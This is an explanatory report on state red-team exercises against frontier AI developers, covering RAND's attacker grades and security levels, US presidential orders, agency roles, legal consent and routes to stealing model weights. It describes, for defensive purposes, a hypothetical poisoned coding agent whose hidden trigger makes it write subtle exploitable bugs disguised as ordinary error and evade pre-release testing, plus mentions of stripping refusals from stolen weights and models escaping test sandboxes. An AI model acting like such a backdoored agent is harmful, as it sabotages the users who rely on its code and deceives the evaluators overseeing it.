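# National Security Red-Team Exercises Against AI Developers, from Training Data to Deployment

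## What a security red team of an AI developer attacks

A red team is a group that has permission to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A national security red-team exercise against an AI developer would use the skills of an intelligence or defence agency against a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It would target the company's networks, buildings, staff, suppliers and development pipeline, the series of stages from collecting data to operating a finished model for customers. Researchers have proposed such exercises in some detail, but no agency has published an account of one that covered a whole pipeline.

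Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a hypothetical attack in late 2028 that suggests what a security red team would look for. Chinese intelligence operatives send tailored phishing emails to staff at a leading AI company. They steal the logins of several engineers who work on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and code. The operatives use those logins to gain lasting access to the company's internal systems, but they leave the model alone. They study the software that filters the training data, work out what gets past it, and flood public code repositories with that kind of material.

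The company uses the material in its next training run, which produces a coding agent that behaves normally until it detects signs of an American software project, such as a naming style that only federal contractors use. Then it writes subtle, exploitable bugs, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary AI error. Within weeks of release, millions of engineers are using the agent, and the operatives use the bugs to break into payment systems, military systems and industrial controls. The company finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, and years' worth of software needs rewriting.

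Engineers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behaviour like this, which a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. The operatives in the story never steal the model, so a company that watched only for large files leaving its network would have seen nothing wrong.

Information security has long described this difference in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered a system or its data; the backdoored coding agent is a failure of integrity. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre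 with traffic until the service goes down. Banerjee and Aarne think the market takes care of availability, because outages cost revenue at once, and that confidentiality has had some attention but integrity far too little. The *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the AI security unit of the US National Security Agency, covers all three and describes the job as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

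### From raw data to a running service

The pipeline begins with training data. Developers scrape much of it from public sources, buy some from commercial suppliers and generate more with existing models. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to protect models from theft, that much of this data is hardly secret. An attacker has more to gain by adding malicious samples to the data than by stealing it. The filters meant to catch such samples are also a target. An attacker with a copy of the filter code can see what will get through, and one who can replace a good filter with a bad one hardly needs to disguise the samples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant samples they know to be malicious, to check that the filters still catch them. A compromised model used to generate training data could also pass its hidden behaviour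 on to later models.

The most portable thing to steal from pre-training is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the techniques and design knowledge that make training cheaper or models better. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen training method can be more useful than a stolen model because it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some of these secrets are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A training run is also hard to guard against tampering because the weights change at every step, which leaves no fixed version to check them against. An attacker who only wanted to slow a rival down could put bugs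 into the training software.

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and behaves as its developer intends. It mostly uses private data, so an attacker usually needs an insider or stolen access. Someone with that access can read the data filters and write poisoned examples tailored to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than material from the open internet, because they have worried more about outsiders than insiders. The one way in from outside is through users' ratings. If a developer trains on them, attackers can coax bad answers out of the model and rate those answers highly. Post-training methods are also worth stealing. They cost little to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download.

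Once training ends, most of what the company has paid for is in a set of files containing the model's weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, but less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can also escape the developer's safeguards, because someone running the model privately avoids all monitoring and can train away its refusals.

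An attacker might also want to change the stored weights. Crude damage is fairly easy to spot, because engineers can compare the model with saved versions and see that its error rate has jumped. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. To detect this, they propose a checksum, a short number that engineers compute from the file and that changes if the file does. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of any other organisation that runs its own copy.

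Attackers may also target evaluation, the testing before release, to learn what the tests are. An attacker who knows them can choose a backdoor trigger that never comes up in testing. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that it stays inactive during testing. Attackers also have reason to alter the test records, because attaching a clean result to the wrong version of a model would let a compromised version go forward as if it had passed. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to keep cryptographically signed records linking each saved version to its training data and test results.

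Releasing a model involves approving it and then transferring its files. An attacker could interfere with either step to get an untested model into service, by forging the approval or swapping the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, and someone independent to confirm that the model in service is the one they approved.

Once a model is deployed, attackers may try to steal customers' questions and the model's answers. They may also try to copy the model's behaviour, and RAND's 38 routes to stolen weights include reconstructing or imitating a model through its public interface. An attacker with internal access could take the service down or alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, perhaps to include a backdoor's trigger. AI companies also use their own models to write code and want them to automate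 research, so a compromised model can end up working on its successor, with access that an outside hacker would struggle to get.

### Breaking in, then tampering

Banerjee and Aarne divide a typical attack on integrity into two phases. First, the attackers get into the company's infrastructure by hacking the network, stealing credentials or using an insider. Then they exploit the machine-learning process, either to make the model worse ("sabotage") or to make it serve the attackers ("subversion").

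Few teams are good at both breaking into a network and tampering with a model. Conventional red teams know how to break in, but typically have little idea how changing a dataset will affect the resulting model. Specialists in machine-learning security understand those effects, but may never have run an operation with the patience and stealth of a state intelligence service. Rather than look for the few people who can do both, Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the work. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attempt the break-in, while specialist firms would be given access at the start and attempt the tampering.

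Testing the two skills separately is sensible, but it has a drawback. In the 2028 story, an attacker with stolen logins has to realise that they should read the filter code, a step that neither skill covers alone. Two separate exercises could both go well without anyone learning whether a real attacker would make that connection, or whether the company's defenders would notice if one did.

An attacker can poison public data without breaking into the developer's network. Anyone can publish text or code that a developer may later collect, and Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 this way in 2025. But an outsider has less control over the result. The developer's filters may remove the poisoned data, it may not end up in the training set, and it may not have the intended effect if it does. The operatives in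 the story could have filled those repositories without sending any deceptive emails, but they broke in to find out what would work. A red team that tested only the company's network would miss the easier attack through public data.

### Red teams, penetration tests and tests of the model

A red-team exercise most closely resembles a penetration test, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both. In NIST's definition of penetration testing, assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", try to get around a system's security features. NIST defines a red-team exercise as a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes to assess its security as a whole. NIST's fuller guidance, which myctrl.tools reproduces, adds attacks on people by email, by telephone, in conversation or by looking over someone's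 shoulder. Under that guidance, the exercise also tests the organisation's ability to defend itself.

If the target is a dummy weights file, penetration testers might spend two weeks looking for holes in the login system that guards it. A red team could ignore the login system and go after a supplier, an engineer's laptop or the help desk, and the exercise would also test whether the blue team, the company's own defenders, detected the attack. The distinction matters in US government purchasing. *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises*, a page from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to document each exercise in a red team test plan and report the results.

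When an AI company announces that it has "red-teamed" a new model, it often means that testers tried to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. This jailbreak testing is useful, but it examines the model's answers, not the company's defences. Someone with a stolen login could still copy a model that refuses every dangerous request, and its refusals would then offer little protection. Questioning a model is also a poor way to discover whether someone has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne think tests that look only at inputs and outputs are unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. They put more hope in examining the weights directly.

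Governments also test how much a model knows about hacking or about biological and chemical weapons. These tests examine what somebody could do with the model and don't involve attacking the developer. The results matter for security because a model that could help kill a lot of people needs its weights better protected, but they don't show whether the weights have that protection.

### RAND's attacker grades and security levels

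How well protected a company is depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged. The figures are rough equivalents for a single operation.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
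| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | About 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states |

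RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It puts a criminal gang and a single employee with a grievance and a valid pass together in OC3 because the two cost about the same to defend against. Nevo uses simple arithmetic in the interview to show why the employee belongs so high up the scale. If 50 people can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each of them is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are is 0.98^50, or a little over a third.

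The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker grades. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker, a system at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations, and so on. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight, on the assumption that a strong attacker will already know a way through some of them. At SL5, the stored weights are kept on a network with no outside connection.

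Testing also becomes more demanding at higher security levels. SL2 calls for outside reviews, and SL3 for an elite external red team with substantial funding, access to the designs and code, and instructions to test insider threats. At SL4, the developer must continuously try to extract the weights and must also red-team its physical security.

These levels are based on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about the lower levels but not the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thinks the second view is slightly overstated, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. He thinks the evidence already rules out another claim he heard from some experts, that standard industry practice is enough protection against even the most capable states.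 RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities to run trained models, though a working facility is still some way off.

The levels also cover less than the phrase "security level" suggests. RAND wrote them to address the theft of weights and deliberately left out poisoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for research secrets, and point out that a company might reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Banerjee and Aarne want standards at levels 3 to 5 to cover integrity too. Until such standards exist, a developer's claim to meet SL3, even if true, doesn't address whether someone could have backdoored its model.

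An OC4 attacker's headcount and budget are easy for a red team to copy. But the definition of OC4 also includes vast existing infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, none of which a private company can buy. RAND also warns against judging a state's reach by the market price of an attack, because a service that has already developed its tools can reuse them at little extra cost. A commercial red team with 100 people and $10 million would therefore still be weaker than the opponent it was imitating. RAND's SL4 benchmark accordingly lists experience of dealing with intelligence agencies among its red-teaming requirements.

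## Which agencies can test AI developers, and under what authority

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which instructs US intelligence agencies to help AI developers with security. Section 4(c) assigns the work to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the Energy Department and the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It gave the four officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. Its AI Security Center, which it has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, is responsible for the agency's part of the work.

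A partnership may include shared intelligence about threats, joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and research that companies can't do alone. It may also include better physical and digital security for data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get. Every item is optional, so a monthly briefing on Chinese hacking groups would satisfy the text. Trump also made the work depend on available money and gave companies no legal right to any of it.

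The memo doesn't define "joint AI red-team exercise", which could mean an attack on a developer or jailbreak testing. It does define "AI security", as protection across the whole "AI technology stack", from chips and data centres through data pipelines and labelling systems to models. If the exercises cover that whole stack, an agency could attack a company's entire development pipeline under section 4(c) without a new presidential order, as long as the company agreed.

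Two other provisions would make such an exercise easier to run. Trump asked officials to plan an AI test range for national security uses, where a red team might attack a replica of part of the pipeline without endangering a real training run. He also told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems, including high-security ones. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

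### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The government has published no list of partner companies and no account of a joint exercise. Both sides would have reasons to keep an exercise quiet, so the lack of publication is only weak evidence that none took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partnerships involve more than exchanging warnings.

On 4 October Trump unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that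 usually works with companies on cyber defence, was absent from the project. Later that month the NSA (2026) joined CISA and other bodies in publishing advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents.

The clearest official sign of partnerships came on 8 December, when the NSA said it was working with AI labs because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The passages Lotz quotes from the statement don't name any company or mention red-team exercises.

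### The 30-day review of new models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The two are easy to confuse because the NSA has a central part in both. Under the order, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or approval.

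Like other tests of what a model can do, the review does not examine the developer's own defences. The order sets security conditions on the government's access during the review, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. It sets no equivalent conditions for the developer, which holds the model for much longer.

The review could still help someone planning a red-team exercise. The designation would show which developers most need an exercise, because a model that is very good at hacking is more attractive to steal. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects that participating companies may also face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and their own red-team results. The answers would help a red team choose its targets.

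Little else about the review is public. AI companies went to the White House on 4 August to discuss the draft framework, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order has the government share assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for a response. A developer could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not much about why. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that the White House also told developers it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

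### The NSA, CISA, CAISI and the FBI

The NSA has most of the relevant skill but fairly little power over private companies. Its director is the National Manager for national security systems, the networks that the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified information. That role covers an AI model running on one of those networks, but normally not the commercial data centre where the developer trained it. The NSA can therefore help protect the government's copy of a model on its own authority, but it needs an invitation to examine how the company made the model.

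CISA protects civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Under the June order, it issues binding directives to federal civilian agencies, helps design the model review, and joins the Treasury and the NSA in setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The directives don't bind AI companies, but Wilson Sonsini points out that they can affect companies indirectly because agencies often write them into contracts.

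The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian office within NIST, the US standards institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both now work under updated terms. The NSA's October release refers to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

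Joint agency testing predates NSPM-11. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chaired the TRAINS taskforce, whose members included the NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. NIST said members would develop ways to evaluate AI and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The plan focused on the dangers of AI models, with little sign that it included simulated attacks on the companies that build them.

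The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States. Section 4(c) doesn't name it, but Trump addressed the memo to its director, among others, and Government Executive (2026) lists it among the agencies that are to build close relationships with AI companies. It would be most useful on insider threats, since it knows how foreign services recruit employees. It would also need some warning of an exercise, because a company's blue team might detect the red team and rightly call the FBI. Trump told agencies to coordinate their work with companies "when practicable", and that coordination ought to prevent a criminal investigation into a friendly red team.

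### What the NSA already does for defence contractors

The NSA has some experience testing private companies. Any firm with a current War Department contract or access to the department's non-public information, including an AI developer that sells to the department, qualifies for the free services in the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* (DIB means defence industrial base). The NSA offers a filter that blocks malicious internet addresses, a survey of everything the company exposes to the internet, non-public intelligence about attackers, and penetration testing. Companies can choose any or all of these. They first sign a framework agreement, according to the NSA's leaflet *DIB Services* (2024).

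The penetration testing is automated. It uses NodeZero, software from the security company Horizon3.ai that attacks a customer's internal network and can imitate either an outsider or a malicious employee. After the customer fixes a flaw, the software repeats the attack to check the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reported results that the NSA's Bailey Bickley presented at a security conference. In the first year, the tests found 50,000 vulnerabilities across 200 contractors, which dealt with more than 70 per cent of them. At one research company, the software took five minutes to reach over three million files, including sensitive material on nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Horizon3.ai said the median time to take over a domain, the system that controls a company's user accounts and computers, was 13 minutes.

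These figures show that private companies will let the NSA arrange attacks on their networks, and that they fix much of what it finds. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI developers, because the NSA designed the testing for small businesses that may have no security staff, and the software looks for weaknesses common in ordinary office networks. The testing doesn't involve sending anyone to the data centre, bribing an engineer or adding poisoned examples to training data. A developer that passed could reasonably think it had avoided common mistakes, but it would know very little about how it would fare against attackers at RAND's OC4 grade.

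### Consent and computer-crime law

A red team breaks into computers, which is normally a crime. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Commercial penetration testers stay within the law by getting written permission from whoever controls the system, which has to state which systems they may attack. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not if they merely use their access for an improper purpose. In an assumed-breach test, where the red team starts with something like an employee's account, the legality of a particular step could therefore depend on the scope of the written permission.

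The statute has an exception for any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US law enforcement or intelligence agency. The words "lawfully authorized" mean that the agency needs a legal basis from outside the exception. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of an American company's private systems, and Congress has given the NSA no general power to inspect AI developers. Investigators also couldn't get an ordinary search warrant for an exercise, because it doesn't start from suspicion of a crime. The obvious basis is the company's consent, which fits the word "willing" in NSPM-11.

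Consent matters even more for private firms that help with the testing. Under Banerjee and Aarne's division of labour, intelligence agencies would break in and specialist companies would try to tamper with the model. As private firms, these companies couldn't safely assume that the government's exception covered them, so they would want permission of their own.

A red team that imitates a modern attacker will probably use AI agents. If an agent uses a stolen password to enter a supplier's network, the developer's permission won't cover that access. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that deploy agents to consider whether an agent's behaviour could count as exceeding authorised access. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

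A developer also can't give permission on behalf of everyone a foreign intelligence service would target to reach it. Its engineers own their personal phones and home networks, its data suppliers run their own systems, and its customers have a privacy interest in their conversations with the model. For each of these routes, a lawful red team has to get separate permission, use a stand-in, or leave the route untested and record that it did so.

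Cloud computing makes this problem much larger, because developers rent many of the machines they use to train and run models. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* discusses how far the government, too, depends on infrastructure it doesn't own. Large cloud providers generally let customers test the resources they rent but forbid attacks on the underlying shared systems, because these could affect other customers. Yet a capable state might well attack those shared systems, through the provider's administrators or a flaw in the software that separates customers from one another.

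Testing that layer would require an agreement between the agency, the developer and the cloud provider. This could be commercially awkward because Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing and also build frontier models. If one of them hosted a competing developer's training run, someone from the provider would probably need to join the control group, the few people who know about the exercise and can stop it. The developer would then be sharing a list of its weaknesses with a competitor. Restricting the findings to named security staff would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to trust the provider to follow the restriction.

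### Bills in Congress

Congress could make testing compulsory, and several members want it to. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration in October 2026 to require federal safety standards and independent testing. Their letter called for more rigorous tests for both security threats and "sandbox evasion", in which a model escapes a closed test environment.

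Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, though none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

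The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest difference to a security red team. Evaluators working inside a company could see how staff handle weights, passwords and training data, and the company couldn't opt out. But the red team would still need consent to attack systems unless the final text explicitly authorized intrusions and addressed the cloud provider's systems. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

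All three bills would put the new regulator in a civilian department. This would shift authority away from the NSA, which Trump chose to run the classified model tests, but much of the expertise would remain there. A Commerce regulator would probably need an intelligence agency's help to find out whether a developer could resist a foreign intelligence service.

Another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, comes closer to the subject. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a discussion draft that would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment and "security testing of frontier AI models", but that phrase seems to refer mainly to tests of models rather than of their developers.

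### Britain and the European Union

Britain divides the work between a civilian body and an intelligence agency. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards, and has relied on agreements with developers to do so. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government and industry on defending networks. It also approves private companies to do penetration tests on government systems and critical infrastructure through its CHECK scheme.

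That scheme could extend an agency's reach without putting its own staff inside every network, because private testers do the work to a standard set by the centre. But Britain hasn't published an account of an exercise that attacked an AI developer's whole pipeline. The law is similar to the American one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, so a tester needs the consent of whoever controls the system.

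The European Union goes further than either country in expecting developers to test their own security. Under its AI Act, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models must protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to comply. A developer that signs it sets a security goal and names the kinds of attacker it aims to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures for checking security include independent outside reviews, red-teaming, and rewards for reporting flaws in public-facing systems.

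This differs from a national security exercise in who attacks and how strong the attack is. A developer could hire a commercial red team, fix the weaknesses it found and make good progress toward meeting the code without anyone trying the methods of a top state attacker. The code allows a developer to include foreign intelligence services among the attackers it expects. But the EU has no signals intelligence agency that could imitate one, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states. A European exercise at the NSA's level would need a member state's agency, and the developer might reasonably be concerned about which of the 27 governments would see the results.

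### The objection to using a spy agency

The NSA is well suited to imitating foreign spies because it spies on foreigners itself, which is also the main reason for a developer to hesitate before letting it run a test. A good red team would learn which accounts can reach the weights, which alarms the defenders ignore and how to change a model without anyone noticing. An intelligence agency could use that knowledge to read foreign customers' conversations, or to take a model that the company had refused to provide. Nothing published shows that the NSA has used a test of an AI developer in this way, but it would have an incentive to do so, as would GCHQ.

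The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", Defense One reported. The same article cites New York Times reporting that the agency was trying out Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, to test the defences of US military networks, and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA might therefore examine Anthropic's defences while also wanting to use the company's models against foreign networks.

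The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a conflict over buying AI could affect a security exercise. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". Nguyen and Horowitz explain that Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

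NSPM-11 then strengthened the government's bargaining position by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. The NSA is in the same department as the Pentagon's negotiators, who would have an obvious use for an NSA red-team report showing exactly how Anthropic updates, restricts or switches off its models. A company that depends on government contracts might also find it hard to refuse an exercise, even one described as voluntary in section 4(c).

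Defense One reports, however, that the NSA obtained carve-outs with Anthropic and was using Mythos while the dispute continued. Security staff at a company and an agency can evidently work together while their superiors are in court. But parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during a separate argument over export controls. A similar loss of access could quickly end an exercise that took months to plan.

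Supporters of the NSA's involvement usually argue that nobody else knows enough about current attacks. Commercial testers can read public accounts of past attacks, but the NSA can see some operations while they are under way. Its services for contractors already use non-public signs of malicious activity from its signals intelligence. A red team without that knowledge might prepare a developer for outdated attacks.

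Bickley's conference talk somewhat weakens this argument. She said that Chinese state hackers still preferred to get in through publicly known flaws that companies hadn't patched, because defenders "make it easy on them". Any competent commercial red team can test for those. But her audience was thinking about small defence contractors, and a frontier developer should be a harder target. The case for the NSA is much stronger when a company has already fixed the known flaws and wants to know what a determined state would try next.

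Even then, an agency can share what it knows about attackers without learning the developer's weaknesses. The NSA could brief a commercial red team with security clearances, and the team could report only to the developer. The attack would probably be less realistic, because an intelligence service may not share its best information with a contractor and can't hand over its interception network at all. A developer has to weigh that loss of realism against how much it trusts the agency.

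The events of December 2026 gave developers reason to be careful. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on an NSA effort concerning research that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and likened the effort to a secret regulatory regime. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, as well as a rule giving it the first look at any significant code-breaking results.

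The NSA released its statement about defending the labs two days later, seemingly in reply to these reports. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down and said its help would let companies develop "at full speed with confidence". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA would be asking the labs to accept its protection from foreign spies and, separately, to give it early access to their research. A red team searching for a dummy weights file might well come across a real cryptography result.

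The June order requires limits on use and disclosure when a developer gives the government a model to review. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 has no such requirement for red-team exercises, so a developer would have to negotiate those limits in its own agreement before the exercise started.

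## Testing the theft of model weights and research secrets

A red team trying to steal a model's weights could start from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 routes to them in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks on AI software, wiretaps and similar interception, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and spying with human agents. Attackers have already used the great majority of these routes, although most of the study's examples come from outside AI.

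RAND also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each grade of attacker was to succeed by each route. The experts were to assume an average technology company with basic (SL1) security, and to count an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. They rated eight routes as probably infeasible for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. Those eight are the strongest reason to involve an intelligence agency, since a good commercial red team should be able to imitate most of the others.

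The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about hacking and weaker attackers, but their answers varied widely on suppliers, physical entry, human agents and the strongest states. A national security exercise would spend much of its money on the areas where their answers varied, so even one well-documented exercise would add a lot to current knowledge.

Whatever the route, the control group would want to know how far the red team got, whether the blue team noticed, how quickly it stopped the attack, and whether anything blocked the bulk copying of a large file. At SL3, RAND's rule is that testers attack each of the two security layers separately, and the whole system fails if either layer fails, even if the other holds.

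### Stolen logins and excessive access

Stealing a login is cheap. RAND cites a $400-a-month phishing service that defeats common forms of two-step login, and a 2022 breach of Uber that began with just tailored deceptive messages. Physical security keys are much harder to phish, and SL2 requires them for anyone who handles the weights. A red team can check whether the company enforces that rule for everyone, including contractors and people who have lost their keys.

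The more informative test is an assumed-breach exercise, which starts as if a login has already been stolen. The control group gives the red team an ordinary employee's account and records how many more accounts and systems the team needs to reach a dummy weights file. If it needs none, the company has given too many people access. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. The red team can compare these limits with the permissions it finds, including forgotten ones.

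Some of the most dangerous accounts belong to people who do no AI research. Several experts told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain administrators or legal staff open sensitive systems in an emergency. It can bypass several defences at once, and some people who have it know little about security. A red team that sent deceptive emails only to researchers would not test these people.

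Extra copies of the weights are another weak point. In 2024, RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needed full access to the weights, which violated RAND's SL3 rules. Researchers who use such tools have a good reason to keep a copy somewhere convenient. RAND also cites Microsoft AI researchers who accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023. An exercise should therefore record how many copies the red team finds outside managed storage and how many of those the blue team already knew about.

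An attacker with enough logins might also try to change the software that guards the weights. SL3 requires two people to approve such a change. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, because an attacker who controls several employees' laptops could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. A red team can submit a harmless change and see whether anyone objects before it takes effect.

### Software flaws and suppliers' code

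A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. RAND reports that zero-days sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million. In an earlier RAND study, the median time before an outsider discovered the same flaw was five years. Strong states may hold dozens of zero-days. Two layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two but are unlikely to stop one who has fifty, which is why SL4 and SL5 add more layers.

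An intelligence agency might not want to use a secret software flaw, or zero-day, on a friendly target, because an alert blue team could discover it. The control group can get much of the same information by assuming the flaw exists. It picks a product, such as the company's remote-access software, gives the red team the access that a zero-day would provide, and times the response. This tests whether the company's other defenses hold, but not how hard the product itself is to break into.

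Attackers can also use old flaws. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's home computer that lacked a fix released more than two years earlier. Attackers got into the American retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. RAND also cites a December 2022 compromise of a component used by PyTorch, one of the main toolkits for building AI models.

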